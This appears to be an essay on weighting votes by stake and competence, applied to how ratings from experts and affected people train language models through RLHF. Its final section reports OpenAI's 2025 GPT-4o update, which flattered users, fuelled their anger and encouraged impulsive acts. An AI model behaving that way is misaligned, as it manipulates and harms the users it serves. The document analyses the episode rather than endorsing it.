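When each voter has one vote, North beats Middle, Middle beats South, and South beats North, each by two votes to one. Whichever site the voters choose, a majority would prefer another. This is the Condorcet paradox, one of the best-known problems with majority rule.

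If the weights are set separately for each pair, Ewa has a weight of only 1 in the choice between North and Middle, because she is almost as well off with either. Middle beats North by 3 to 2 and South by 10 to 3, and North beats South by 10 to 4. The cycle disappears, and the order matches the totals. This always happens, because each weighted vote compares two options' totals, and a ranking by totals can't contain a cycle.

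A single weight for each person would lose this advantage. If each person's weight were the difference in value between their best and worst sites, Ewa would have a weight of 10 and the others 3 each. She would outvote them on every question and choose North, although Middle is worth 3 to Jan and only 1 less than North to her. Her large stake is in avoiding South, and it should not determine the choice between North and Middle.

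Setting a separate weight for each pair of options would be laborious. Ten options make 45 pairs, so officials would need 45 weights for every voter. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit this may be tedious, and offer the theorem as a guide to reducing the worst failures of majority rule.

### When voters may mistake their own interests

In reality, a villager may vote against a move that she would later have been glad of. Combining the two models allows for this. The formula below illustrates how, under some convenient assumptions.

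Suppose that a voter has a stake of s and votes for the option that is better for her with probability p. Officials know s and p, but beforehand they have no idea which option is better for her, and nobody else's vote gives them a clue. If she votes for A, there is a probability of p that choosing A will gain her s, and a probability of 1 − p that it will lose her s. Her expected gain from A is

sp − s(1 − p) = s(2p − 1)

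The total expected gain from choosing A rather than B is the sum of s(2p − 1) for A's voters minus the same sum for B's voters, where s is a voter's stake and p is the probability that she votes for the option that is better for her. The best weight for each voter is therefore s(2p − 1). A voter who always knows her own interests has a weight equal to her stake, as in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero, however much she has at stake, because her vote gives no information about which option is better for her.

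Competence matters much less here than when there is one right answer. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the log-odds weight rises from 2.20 to 6.91, and it has no upper limit. With a stake of 1, the mixed weight rises only from 0.8 to 0.998, and can never exceed 1. Someone who is almost certain to know the right answer for everyone should overrule many people who are less sure, but we learn nothing about other people's interests from someone who is almost certain about her own.

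In a second example, an expert is right with probability 0.9 and has a stake of 1, while two residents are each right with probability 0.6 and each have a stake of 5.

| | Expert | Each resident |
|---|---|---|
| Weight if one answer is right for everyone | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Weight if each person has her own interests | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The expert prevails even when both residents disagree with her if there is one right answer, but either resident alone outweighs her if each person has her own interests. In the second case, she still has some influence when all three vote, because any two of them outweigh the third, just as they would with one vote each.

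Suppose each person receives her whole stake if the option that is better for her wins, and nothing otherwise. The last column gives the average total for the three of them under each rule.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the right shared answer | Average total with private interests |
|---|---|---|
| The expert decides | 0.90 | 5.9 |
| One resident decides | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| One vote each | 0.79 | 6.2 |

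Tossing a coin would give an average total of 5.5. Even if everyone knew her own interests perfectly, the average would be only 8.25, because some people must lose when interests conflict.

In this example, using the wrong rule does more harm when there is a right answer. Giving everyone one vote lowers the chance of finding it from 0.90 to 0.79, while letting the expert decide lowers the average private total only from 6.2 to 5.9. The second loss is small because the residents know too little about their own interests for more weight to help them much. If they judged their interests as well as the expert judges hers, the average total under one vote each would rise from 6.2 to 7.7. The expert may therefore do more good by explaining the options than by casting a heavier vote.

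The polder involved both kinds of question, so a single set of weights would be wrong for one part of the decision or the other. Officials could instead put the engineering question to experts, then hold a stake-weighted vote on whether to build, informed by the experts' answer. Landa and Pevnick's doubts about separating means from ends would apply here too, since officials would have to ask the experts a question narrow enough to have a right answer.

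### Why officials can't simply ask for people's stakes

People usually know their own stakes better than officials do. Economists have studied which voting rule is best when people reveal their preferences honestly only if it serves them, and nobody can pay anyone else for a vote. In *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) consider a choice between two options when each person's preferences are private and independent of everyone else's. The rule with the highest expected total welfare is a weighted majority rule in which each person's weight corresponds to how much she can be expected to gain if her favourite option wins.

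Azrieli and Kim also look for rules that are efficient in a weaker sense, which doesn't require adding up different people's gains. A rule is efficient in this sense if no other rule that rewards honesty would be better for some people and worse for none, judged when each person knows her own preferences but not other people's. They show that the efficient rules are exactly the weighted majority rules, and the choice of weights determines whose interests the rule favours. Since equal votes are therefore efficient too, a critic can't object to them on the ground that another such rule would be better for everyone, and has to say why the people with more at stake should do better.

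Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, explain why such a rule has to rely on expected stakes. Suppose members of a homeowners' association are voting on whether to renovate the pool. If a member could raise the chance of renovation by saying that it was worth 100 to her and not 10, every member in favour would say 100. To give members no reason to exaggerate, the rule must give a member in favour the same average effect on the result however strongly she says she feels, and the same holds for a member against. But officials can use what they know in advance, for example by giving a heavier vote on the pool to a member who swims every day.

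There is a good argument for equal votes when nobody can tell in advance who will have more at stake. Azrieli and colleagues note that equal votes then give the greatest expected total welfare, though a simple majority may not be the right threshold. Some members will care more than others on any given occasion, but no rule can use that difference without giving them a reason to exaggerate.

The threshold for passing a change depends on whether people tend to lose more from an unwanted change than they gain from a welcome one. In *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli 2015), a person gains *a* on average from a change she favours and loses *b* on average from one she opposes. The change is worth making if its supporters' *a*'s add up to more than its opponents' *b*'s. Adding the supporters' *b*'s to both sides gives an equivalent rule. Each person has a weight of *a* + *b*, and the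 change passes if its supporters' weights add up to more than the sum of everyone's *b*'s. If three people would each gain 1 or lose 3, each has a weight of 4 and the threshold is 9, so all three must agree. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson 2006), which derives the best weights for representatives of districts in a union, has a similar threshold for leaving the status quo.

A law might require a voting rule to treat everyone alike, even when officials know that some people usually have more at stake. Azrieli and colleagues find that with two voters, no such rule does better than counting votes. With three or more, a rule that uses reported intensity sometimes can. In their example, two people almost always gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, and a third almost always gains or loses 1. The best rule that only counts votes requires unanimity and gives an average total gain of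 about 2.6. A rule that uses intensity can also pass the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the average to about 5.

The cleverer rule treats identical reports identically, but in effect it lets the first two people decide between themselves and gives the third no influence. To keep everyone honest, it also has to pass the reform after some very unlikely sets of reports, including one in which all three say they would lose 100. That result would be hard to defend to the people who made the reports. The rule also depends on everyone knowing exactly how likely each person is to have each preference. If honesty had to be each person's best choice regardless of what the others did, the rule would lose its advantage over equal votes.

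Another approach is to penalize voters for claiming large stakes. But *Efficient Voting with Penalties* finds that even when the rule's designer can penalize voters, an efficient rule is always some form of weighted majority.

### How much equal votes can lose

Azrieli measures the share of a group's expected gain over a coin toss that is lost under one person, one vote. If everyone has the same probability of favouring a given option, and people gain as much from a decision they like as they lose from one they don't, this share rises as stakes become more unequal. It falls as opinion leans more to one side, because a landslide usually produces the same winner with or without weights.

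In the worst case for equal votes, one person has practically everything at stake and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. In a group of 10,000, she gets her way about 50.4% of the time, whereas she would always get it if she decided alone. Equal votes therefore lose about 99% of the improvement over a coin flip that letting her decide would bring.

These results apply less neatly to the Odra, where the villagers were much more likely than people downstream to oppose the polder. When groups lean in different directions, making stakes more equal can increase the loss from equal votes. Azrieli finds that the original result still holds for people who are equally likely to favour an option, so greater inequality of stakes among the villagers would increase that loss.

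If officials know nothing about people's preferences, they may care more about avoiding a very bad rule than finding the best one. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) call a rule robust if, whatever the probabilities of the different combinations of preferences, at least one person gets her way more than half the time. They prove that the robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. This is a reason to use such a rule, possibly with equal weights, but it doesn't help officials choose the weights.

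### When stakes are known only roughly

Flanigan and colleagues begin with a housing dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city proposed to allow taller buildings so that more people could afford a home. They suppose that 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, and that the proposal is worth 100 to each of them. The other 90% are homeowners, and rejecting the proposal is worth 1 to each of them. In a referendum with equal votes, the homeowners win by nine to one. But for every 100 residents, the proposal is worth 1,000 to the renters and rejecting it is worth only 90 to the homeowners, so the losing option is about 11 times as good as the winner.

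The distortion is the total good of the best option divided by that of the winner. Without information about stakes, it has no upper limit, because the votes would look the same whatever the size of the renters' stake. If each person casts one vote for her favourite option and the votes are weighted by stake, the distortion never exceeds the number of options.

Suppose there are m options and each person's vote is weighted by her stake, which is how much better her favourite option is for her than her least favourite. We can count her least favourite as worth nothing to her. The winner has at least 1/m of the weighted votes, and everyone who voted for it values it at her full stake, so it is worth at least 1/m of all the stakes added together. No option can be worth more than that total, so the best option is at most m times as good as the winner.

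Flanigan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below m − 1 if it uses only people's rankings of the m options and one number for each person's stake. With two options this limit is 1, which agrees with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem that stake weights then pick the best option. With ten options it is 9. This is partly because one number doesn't show whether a person's second choice is nearly as good as her first, as it was for Ewa. A lottery between options can reduce the worst case to roughly the square root of m, but voters might reasonably object to deciding an important question by chance.

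Stake weights don't limit the distortion at all under most of the well-known rules that use full rankings. These rules can elect an option that does well in the rankings even though nobody ranks it first. If every voter cares only about her favourite, that option is worth nothing to anyone. This is a worst case, and in ordinary elections the winner is usually some people's favourite.

The most useful result for practice is that if officials overestimate some people's stakes relative to others' by a factor of up to δ, the distortion grows by at most a factor of δ. Only relative errors matter, because doubling everyone's weight changes nothing. In the Cambridge example, the renters' true stake is 100, and they win if officials give them any weight above 9. If officials underestimate that stake by a factor of more than 11, for example by giving the renters a weight of 8, the homeowners win and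 the result is about 11 times worse than it could have been.

By the same calculation, if officials accept people's own estimates of their stakes and the renters are honest, the homeowners can win only by claiming more than 11 times their true stake. If everybody claims the maximum, the weights become equal and the renters lose again. Rough weights based on visible facts, such as who rents and who owns, are probably safer.

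These bounds apply to the total good, so they don't protect any particular person. A distortion of 2 might mean that everyone got half of what was possible, or that a few people lost everything. Someone who supports stake weights out of respect for those with the most to lose may find the bounds less reassuring than someone who wants the greatest total.

When officials can't estimate stakes at all, Flanigan and colleagues suggest a scheme like Goodin and Tanasoca's, in which voters show what matters most to them by how they divide a fixed amount of voting power among several elections. In Flanigan and colleagues' version, the distortion in each election is at most δm², where δ now reflects how much people differ in their total stakes across all the elections. If everyone has the same total and each election has two options, the bound is 4. If some people have ten times as much at stake overall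 as others, the bound rises to about 40, because everyone still gets the same amount of voting power.

### Overrated experts

Log-odds weights are sensitive to small errors in estimating the accuracy of people who are nearly always right. If an expert's true accuracy is 90% but officials think it is 99%, her weight rises from 2.20 to 4.60. She then outweighs eleven people who are each right 60% of the time, rather than five. Under the mixed formula, the same mistake would raise her weight by less than a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.98 for a stake of 1.

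In small groups, such errors often do no harm, because many sets of weights produce the same winners. For the group of five described above, Shapley and Grofman list several sets that work equally well. The two best members can each have as much as 47% of the total weight or as little as 26%. When an error does change the rule, accuracy may fall only slightly. In the group with accuracies of 65%, 60% and 70%, letting the best member decide alone gives the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 71.9% under equal votes.

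Voters who share an aim may also correct for unequal competence themselves. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2012) models an election in which everyone wants the same outcome but some people are better informed. Some of the less informed abstain and leave the decision to those who know more. People with moderate expertise still vote, even when there are many experts, and turnout in the paper's simple examples is about 50% to 60%. This deference depends on trust that the experts want the same thing, so a villager who expected engineers to favour people downstream would have no reason to abstain.

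### When votes are not independent

Adding log-odds weights treats every vote as independent evidence. Suppose three engineers learned the same method from the same teacher, always agree, and are each right 90% of the time. Together they provide no more evidence than one of them, so their combined weight should be 2.20, but adding their weights gives 6.59.

Suppose that some residents, each right 70% of the time and judging independently, all disagree with the engineers. Three residents can overrule the engineers under the correct weight, but even seven cannot under the mistaken weight, although the engineers have only about a 2% chance of being right when seven residents disagree with them.

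Less extreme correlations also matter. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, J judges estimating a quantity, with a correlation of ρ with each other, are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the figure above 2.

*Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, but that the type whose members' errors are least alike should dominate in a large one. A large group may therefore gain more from variety than from individual skill. People with very different experiences could provide that variety, but they could also share a mistake if, for instance, they all relied on the same newspaper, so their backgrounds alone don't settle how much weight their votes should get.

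Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs whose members tend to agree, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then giving each bloc a weight based on how often it is right. This works well if the blocs are nearly independent of each other, but someone still has to decide who belongs to which bloc.

Sometimes no set of weights produces the best decision rule. Shapley and Grofman imagine three advisers, one of whom is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has bribed him, but nobody knows which one. The other two are each right 80% of the time. If all three agree, they must be wrong. Following the majority gives the right answer 64% of the time. Following it when the advisers are split and doing the opposite when they are unanimous gives the right answer 68% of the time. No weighted vote can follow this second rule, because gaining a supporter with a positive weight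 can't make an option lose.

Correlation has a different effect on the mixed formula, which treats every voter's interests as unrelated to everyone else's. Suppose that 61 of 101 villagers vote against a plan and 40 vote for it, that each has a stake of 1, and that each is right about her own interests with probability 0.6. If their interests are unrelated, each vote has a weight of 0.2, and the expected loss to the village is 21 × 0.2, or 4.2. But if the plan would affect them all in the same way, one side is mistaken. The odds that the majority is right are about 5,000 to 1, so the expected loss is nearly 101.

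The votes and stakes are the same in both cases, but the village's claim against the plan is 24 times as strong in the second. The right weight for the village therefore depends on why its people disagree. Some villagers who accepted the move may have had less to lose, perhaps because they wanted to live nearer their children. Others may have misjudged how the move would affect them. Officials who had only the ballots could not have told the two groups apart.

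## What experts and affected users contribute to AI feedback

Companies that build AI systems also have to decide whose judgement counts and how much. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and it readily reproduces whatever they contain, including falsehoods and abuse. Developers then correct it using ratings from people called annotators. An annotator may be an expert, such as a physician who rates medical answers, or someone affected by the system's behaviour, such as a patient.

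### How ratings train a language model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. Annotators rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. If more than one annotator ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for example by majority. They use the results to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often.

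Reward models usually assume that if two answers have scores r and r′, an annotator will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(r′ − r)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training finds the scores that best fit the annotators' choices. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that this method treats everyone's choices as noisy signs of one true set of scores. If a third of the annotators reject an answer because it insults them, the scores reflect only that the answer wins two times out of three.

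Developers therefore choose who rates, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their ratings. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It chose them partly for their ability to recognise sensitive prompts and partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the model, acknowledges that the contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

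### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne argues that the right choices depend on what annotators are there to do, which developers rarely make clear. He distinguishes three roles.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. If the designers disagree with a rating, they can overrule it. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

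When annotators provide *evidence*, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know, so a surprising rating gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's opinions, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

Under *authority*, a rating gives the designers a reason to act because of who gave it, even if nobody thinks the annotators know best. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature".

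Competence matters most when feedback serves as evidence about facts. A pharmacist's opinion of a dose is better evidence than a random person's, and Coyne would give priority to annotators with the relevant expertise, or even exclude the others. This gives the pharmacist no right to decide anything. The developers follow her ratings because she is probably right, and they could replace her if they found a better source. Estlund's objection to turning experts into bosses is therefore weak here.

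Affected people can be competent too. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, to support the claim that often only people in the right position can foresee how a decision will harm them. A patient might notice that an accurate list of side effects would frighten her into stopping her treatment. This is a reason to have many kinds of annotators, but not to make the number of each kind proportional to its share of the population or to what it has at stake.

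*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some evidence that models miss problems that outside feedback can identify. Language models revised flawed answers with or without feedback on what was wrong. In the more realistic of two tests, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But success meant fixing the problem described in the feedback, so the models that received it had a built-in advantage.

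### Why authority does not yet favour the most affected

Coyne thinks annotators can have authority if they are a random or representative selection of the general population and the designers consent to be bound by them. How much an annotator has at stake is not one of his conditions, so his argument does not establish that people have authority because a system affects them, or that the most affected have the most.

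Like the enfranchisement lottery, a representative panel can easily miss the people with the most to lose. Suppose a government uses a chatbot to advise people who claim a disability benefit, and claimants are 1% of the population. A random panel of 40 people, about as many as OpenAI hired, would include no claimants two times out of three. A larger panel would include some, but claimants would still have only about 1% of the influence.

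Coyne accepts that developers might give extra weight to members of some groups, and that small minorities should perhaps have some influence even when they are too few to earn a seat. But his reasons concern the fair representation of groups, and the people most affected by an answer may not belong to any recognised group. He also thinks developers should seek binding input on politically controversial answers because these affect the whole community. Like the all-affected principle, this is a reason to include people, but it does not settle how much each person should count.

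Weighting by stake therefore needs a further argument, and the obvious candidate is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's appeal to respect. It applies fairly well to the claimant, who may have nowhere else to go for advice, but less well to someone who can switch to another chatbot, because having an alternative reduces her stake.

A voter with a large stake uses her extra votes to protect herself, but an annotator usually rates an answer to a stranger's question. Giving her rating extra weight would then give her power over the stranger's interests, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey object to experts having that kind of power. Weighting ratings by stake makes sense only if developers match annotators to the answers that affect them.

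The InstructGPT paper suggests that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to annotators from that group. This might be because those annotators know more about the harm or because they have a stronger claim to decide. These reasons are distinct. If developers could predict the group's ratings perfectly, they would no longer need its members as a source of evidence, but the members could still object that nobody had asked them.

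### What each role requires

Coyne's account has different implications for each of the developers' four choices.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own ratings, or with other annotators' | Usually one verdict |
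| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about opinions | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't penalise disagreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Don't penalise disagreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

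Suppose six annotators approve of an answer and four do not. If they are judging whether a dose is correct, and each is independently right 70% of the time, the answer is about 84% likely to be correct. If they are a sample of public opinion, the best estimate is that 60% of people approve. If they have authority, the majority may settle the matter. If they are an extension of the developers' own judgment, the developers could review the answer and side with the four. The developers therefore can't know how to use the votes until they decide what role the annotators have.

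*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Developers can give more weight to reliable annotators when there is a true answer, but it is more natural to record the whole spread of opinion when the right label depends on people's own experiences.

Some roles undermine each other when combined. If a company recruits a representative panel and then removes everyone who disagrees with its researchers, it destroys the independence that gave the panel its authority. Coyne also warns of responsibility laundering, in which a company says it deferred to experts or the public but kept control. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. In an example Coyne takes from Estlund, a jury may deserve obedience both because it tends to be right and because its members were chosen at random.

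Vague instructions are also a problem. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but "harmless" could mean harmless by the company's standards, the public's or their own. If contractors chose different meanings, their ratings would not fully serve any of the three roles.

### Separate ratings for separate questions

Coyne's main advice is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the role for annotators that suits each. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, people with medical knowledge could judge whether the doses are right. The company could decide whether the tone should be cheerful or neutral, since there is no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. A sample of the public could report which expressions cause offence, and a representative panel could decide how the chatbot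 should handle a political controversy such as abortion.

But every answer has all of these qualities at once. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. The first scores higher overall only if accuracy has more than two-thirds of the weight. Physicians can judge how accurate each answer is, and patients how clear, but neither skill determines how much accuracy to give up for clarity. Coyne replies that any single score involves such a trade-off, and that developers can ask which of the three roles suits this question too. That is reasonable, but whoever sets the weights may then have more power than any annotator.

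Developers can also have a language model do the rating, guided by written principles, a method known as constitutional AI. They then need far fewer annotators, but someone has to choose the principles. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, members of the public help choose them.

### A model's effects as a weighted sum

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, connect ratings to a model's effect on each person's welfare. They assume that an answer's benefit to a person is the sum of its features, such as length or caution, each weighted by how much that person values it.

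Suppose the model must choose between answers A and B, and A would be better for a person by an amount g. If the model chooses A with probability p, her welfare compared with a coin toss is g(p − ½). Her total welfare U is the average of this over all the choices the model will face. The welfare of the whole population is then

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each w is the weight given to one person. Under the assumption about features, a single list of numbers is enough to calculate every U. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this list the model's *impact*. It records how much of each feature the model's choices deliver on average, compared with tossing a coin. The best model is the one whose impact makes the weighted sum as large as possible.

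The weights come from outside the theory, and setting them in proportion to people's stakes would count those stakes twice. U already includes each person's stake, because g is larger when she has more to gain or lose. With equal weights, the best model chooses A whenever the total gains from A exceed the total losses, which is also the result of a stake-weighted vote in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem.

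Ordinary RLHF also gives annotators weights, though perhaps nobody chose them deliberately. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the prompts in training resemble those in use, a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effects as one that picks an annotator at random for each prompt and gives the answer she would choose. An annotator's influence therefore depends on her share of the ratings. If physicians supply 90% of the ratings of medical answers, the average effects are the same as if a physician chose the answer nine times out of ten.

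This can go badly for a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose answer A is better for one person by 10 and worse for two others by 2 each. The best model always gives A, and total welfare, measured relative to tossing a coin, is 6 × ½ = 3. If each person supplies a third of the ratings and always prefers the answer better for her, RLHF trains a model to give A only a third of the time. Total welfare is then 6 × (⅓ − ½) = −1, which is worse than tossing a coin.

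Wojtowicz and colleagues show that there is no limit to how much welfare can be lost in this way, but the loss was moderate in the four sets of real preferences they examined. In one of these, a record of how 2,387 people chose between chatbot answers, some people still did worse than they would have with a coin toss.

Developers could prevent the worst outcomes by setting a floor, or minimum level, for each person's welfare. If nobody in the example may lose more than 0.5, the model can give A at most 75% of the time, and total welfare falls from 3 to 1.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. It therefore protects people according to how badly they would do, regardless of their expertise.

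All of this assumes that people know what is good for them. If a patient prefers an answer with a dangerous dose, the formula counts her preference as a benefit to her. The formula suits questions on which people's interests differ, but a pharmacist is still needed to judge whether a dose is safe.

### Why people would exaggerate

To avoid the loss in the three-person example, developers need to know that one person cares much more than the others. In RLHF, people can show how much they care by how consistently they choose. The formula for reward models implies that someone who prefers A 73% of the time gains 1 unit from it, and someone who prefers it 99% of the time gains almost 5. A person whose true gain is 1 can therefore increase her influence by choosing A every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under these conditions, exaggerating more always serves her better.

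How consistently people choose between answers is a poor measure of how much they have at stake, even when everyone is honest. A benefits claimant may always choose the slightly clearer of two letters, but waver between two pieces of advice when following the wrong one could make her lose the benefit, because she can't tell which is right.

Numerical ratings can also give evaluators a reason to lie. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The average is 5, but the first evaluator can pull it down to 4 by giving a 0. If the developers use the median, the result is 6 whatever rating she gives. This removes her reason to lie, but her rating then makes no difference even if the answer would do her serious harm.

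Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same trade-off in RLHF. If developers record only which answer each person prefers, nobody can gain by lying, but the person with 10 at stake again counts for no more than the others. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also studies how to remove the incentive to misreport, but it assumes that the annotators represent the population, and honest ratings would not help people missing from the annotator pool.

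Paid contractors have little reason to exaggerate their stake in the answers they rate, because those answers seldom affect them. But people with the best claim to extra weight also have the most to gain by overstating it, as the business owners in Amravati did when grants depended on their reports. As with voting weights, it is probably safer to assign extra weight using facts that developers can check, such as whether an annotator receives the benefit the chatbot gives advice about.

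### Adding expertise to impact

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a formula that rewards both grounds for influence. It weights seven groups, including technical experts, industry and affected communities, when they assess how severely an AI system threatens democracy. Its purpose is to score risks, not to train models, but developers who wanted to weight annotators on both grounds might be tempted to copy it. Each group gets a score

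u = α log L + β × expertise + γ × impact

and its weight is e^u divided by the sum of e^u for all the groups. L measures how well the risk model fits that group. The multiplier α is 1, β ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and γ ranges from 0.8 to 2, with the highest values for affected communities.

Because e^u is always positive, every group gets some weight, even one with no stake. For example, we can take three groups with the same L, score expertise and impact as 0 or 1, and set β and γ to their highest values.

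| Group | Expertise | Impact | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected experts | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Affected people without expertise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 57% |
| People with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |

The experts have nothing at stake but get over a third of the weight. Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights are for. If the groups are estimating how likely a system is to fail, unaffected experts should count heavily, and the extra weight for impact needs justification. If they are deciding how much risk affected people should bear, the experts' share is hard to defend. By contrast, the earlier formula for voters who may mistake their own interests multiplies stake by a measure of competence, so a person with no stake gets no weight.

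The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Sahoo and Chhawacharia give ranges for the multipliers but not for the expertise and impact scores. If the scores in the example were 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, affected people would have over 99% of the weight. The formula also does not account for group size, so a thousand experts could have as much weight as a million residents.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia add a rule that if the groups can't resolve a serious conflict, the most protective assessment from the affected communities prevails. In the hardest cases, this rule matters more than the formula. It is close to a veto and avoids the problem of scale, but someone must still decide who speaks for those communities. The authors admit that they have no clear method for this and that groups might manipulate the weights.

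### People who leave no feedback

Many of the people an AI system affects never use it. A landlord might ask a chatbot for a letter that pressures a tenant to leave, and be pleased with one that misstates the tenant's rights. If the letter benefits him by 1 unit and harms the tenant by 5, it does more harm than good, but only the landlord gives feedback. Job applicants whom an employer screens with AI likewise give no feedback on it. In RLHF, someone who supplies no ratings has zero weight, like a person who is affected by an election but lives outside the voting boundary.

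More feedback from users could therefore make a model worse for everyone else. The InstructGPT paper says that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. Feedback only from users would tend to reward that behaviour. Affected non-users may have as much at stake as affected users, but only the users' stakes show up in the data.

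One remedy is to recruit the missing people as annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, argued that annotators should include members of the groups a model will affect. For instance, tenants could rate letters to tenants even if they had never used the chatbot. Developers would need to work out from each prompt whom the answer might affect. Tenants are easier to identify this way than people who might one day lose money to a scam that a chatbot helped to write.

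Representatives could speak for people who are hard to recruit. Conitzer and colleagues define stakeholders as everyone the system will affect, and suggest that stakeholders might elect or appoint others to give feedback for them. They note that small children and animals may need dedicated representatives. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could act for the wider public. A tenants' union would probably know more about eviction letters than most tenants, so it could contribute competence as well as represent them. But it might also have its own aims, and the tenants would need some way to replace it.

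Developers could also try to simulate the missing ratings. In one of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals, a model learns how people with different characteristics rate answers, then predicts the ratings of a sample that represents all the stakeholders. They hope this would work as long as the simulated people resemble those the model learned from. Non-users may not resemble them. As with simulated votes, the recorded characteristics could miss the important difference between a tenant who uses the chatbot and one who has only received its letters.

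Even if every affected person had a representative, someone would still have to decide how much each should count. Bachmann and colleagues observe that treating everyone's input identically would prevent developers from giving more weight to people who are more affected, and they doubt that this is appropriate for AI. They leave open how to measure how much someone is affected, but think the public should set the weights, perhaps through a council with expert advisers.

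They also argue that people should have a say in whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. Annotators cannot express an opinion on this by comparing answers. A tenant choosing between two eviction letters could help make them more accurate or more polite, but she could not object to landlords using a chatbot to write them.

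## What happens when experts or users supply the feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

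OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. For example, suppose the main reward is 0.7 for a frank answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' ratings is 0.6 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If training uses a weighted average of the two rewards, the flattering answer scores higher once users' ratings have more than 40% of the weight.

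Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later admitted this was a mistake. It promised to block future releases over such doubts, even when user tests look good.

This episode only partly shows expert judgement doing better than popularity. The testers were OpenAI's own model designers, who judged the model by the company's written principles and their own taste. In Coyne's terms, they extended the company's judgement and did not supply outside knowledge of, say, psychology. None of them explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gives no figures for how many testers had doubts or how strongly users preferred the update,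 so it is hard to tell how reasonable the decision was at the time.

The users had a real stake in the model's behaviour, but a thumbs-up only records whether someone liked an answer. A user may enjoy hearing that her plan to leave her job is brilliant, then regret leaving a few months later. The conflict was mainly between what users liked at the time and what served their interests, which nobody measured directly. Giving their ratings more weight because they had more at stake would have made the flattery worse.

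Average ratings also barely reflect the few users with the most to lose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 of them, too few to change the average much. In later work on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without a safety feature. That suggests the feature didn't harm ordinary chats, but the comparison didn't measure whether it helped the people it was for.

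### Can lay readers recognise bad advice?

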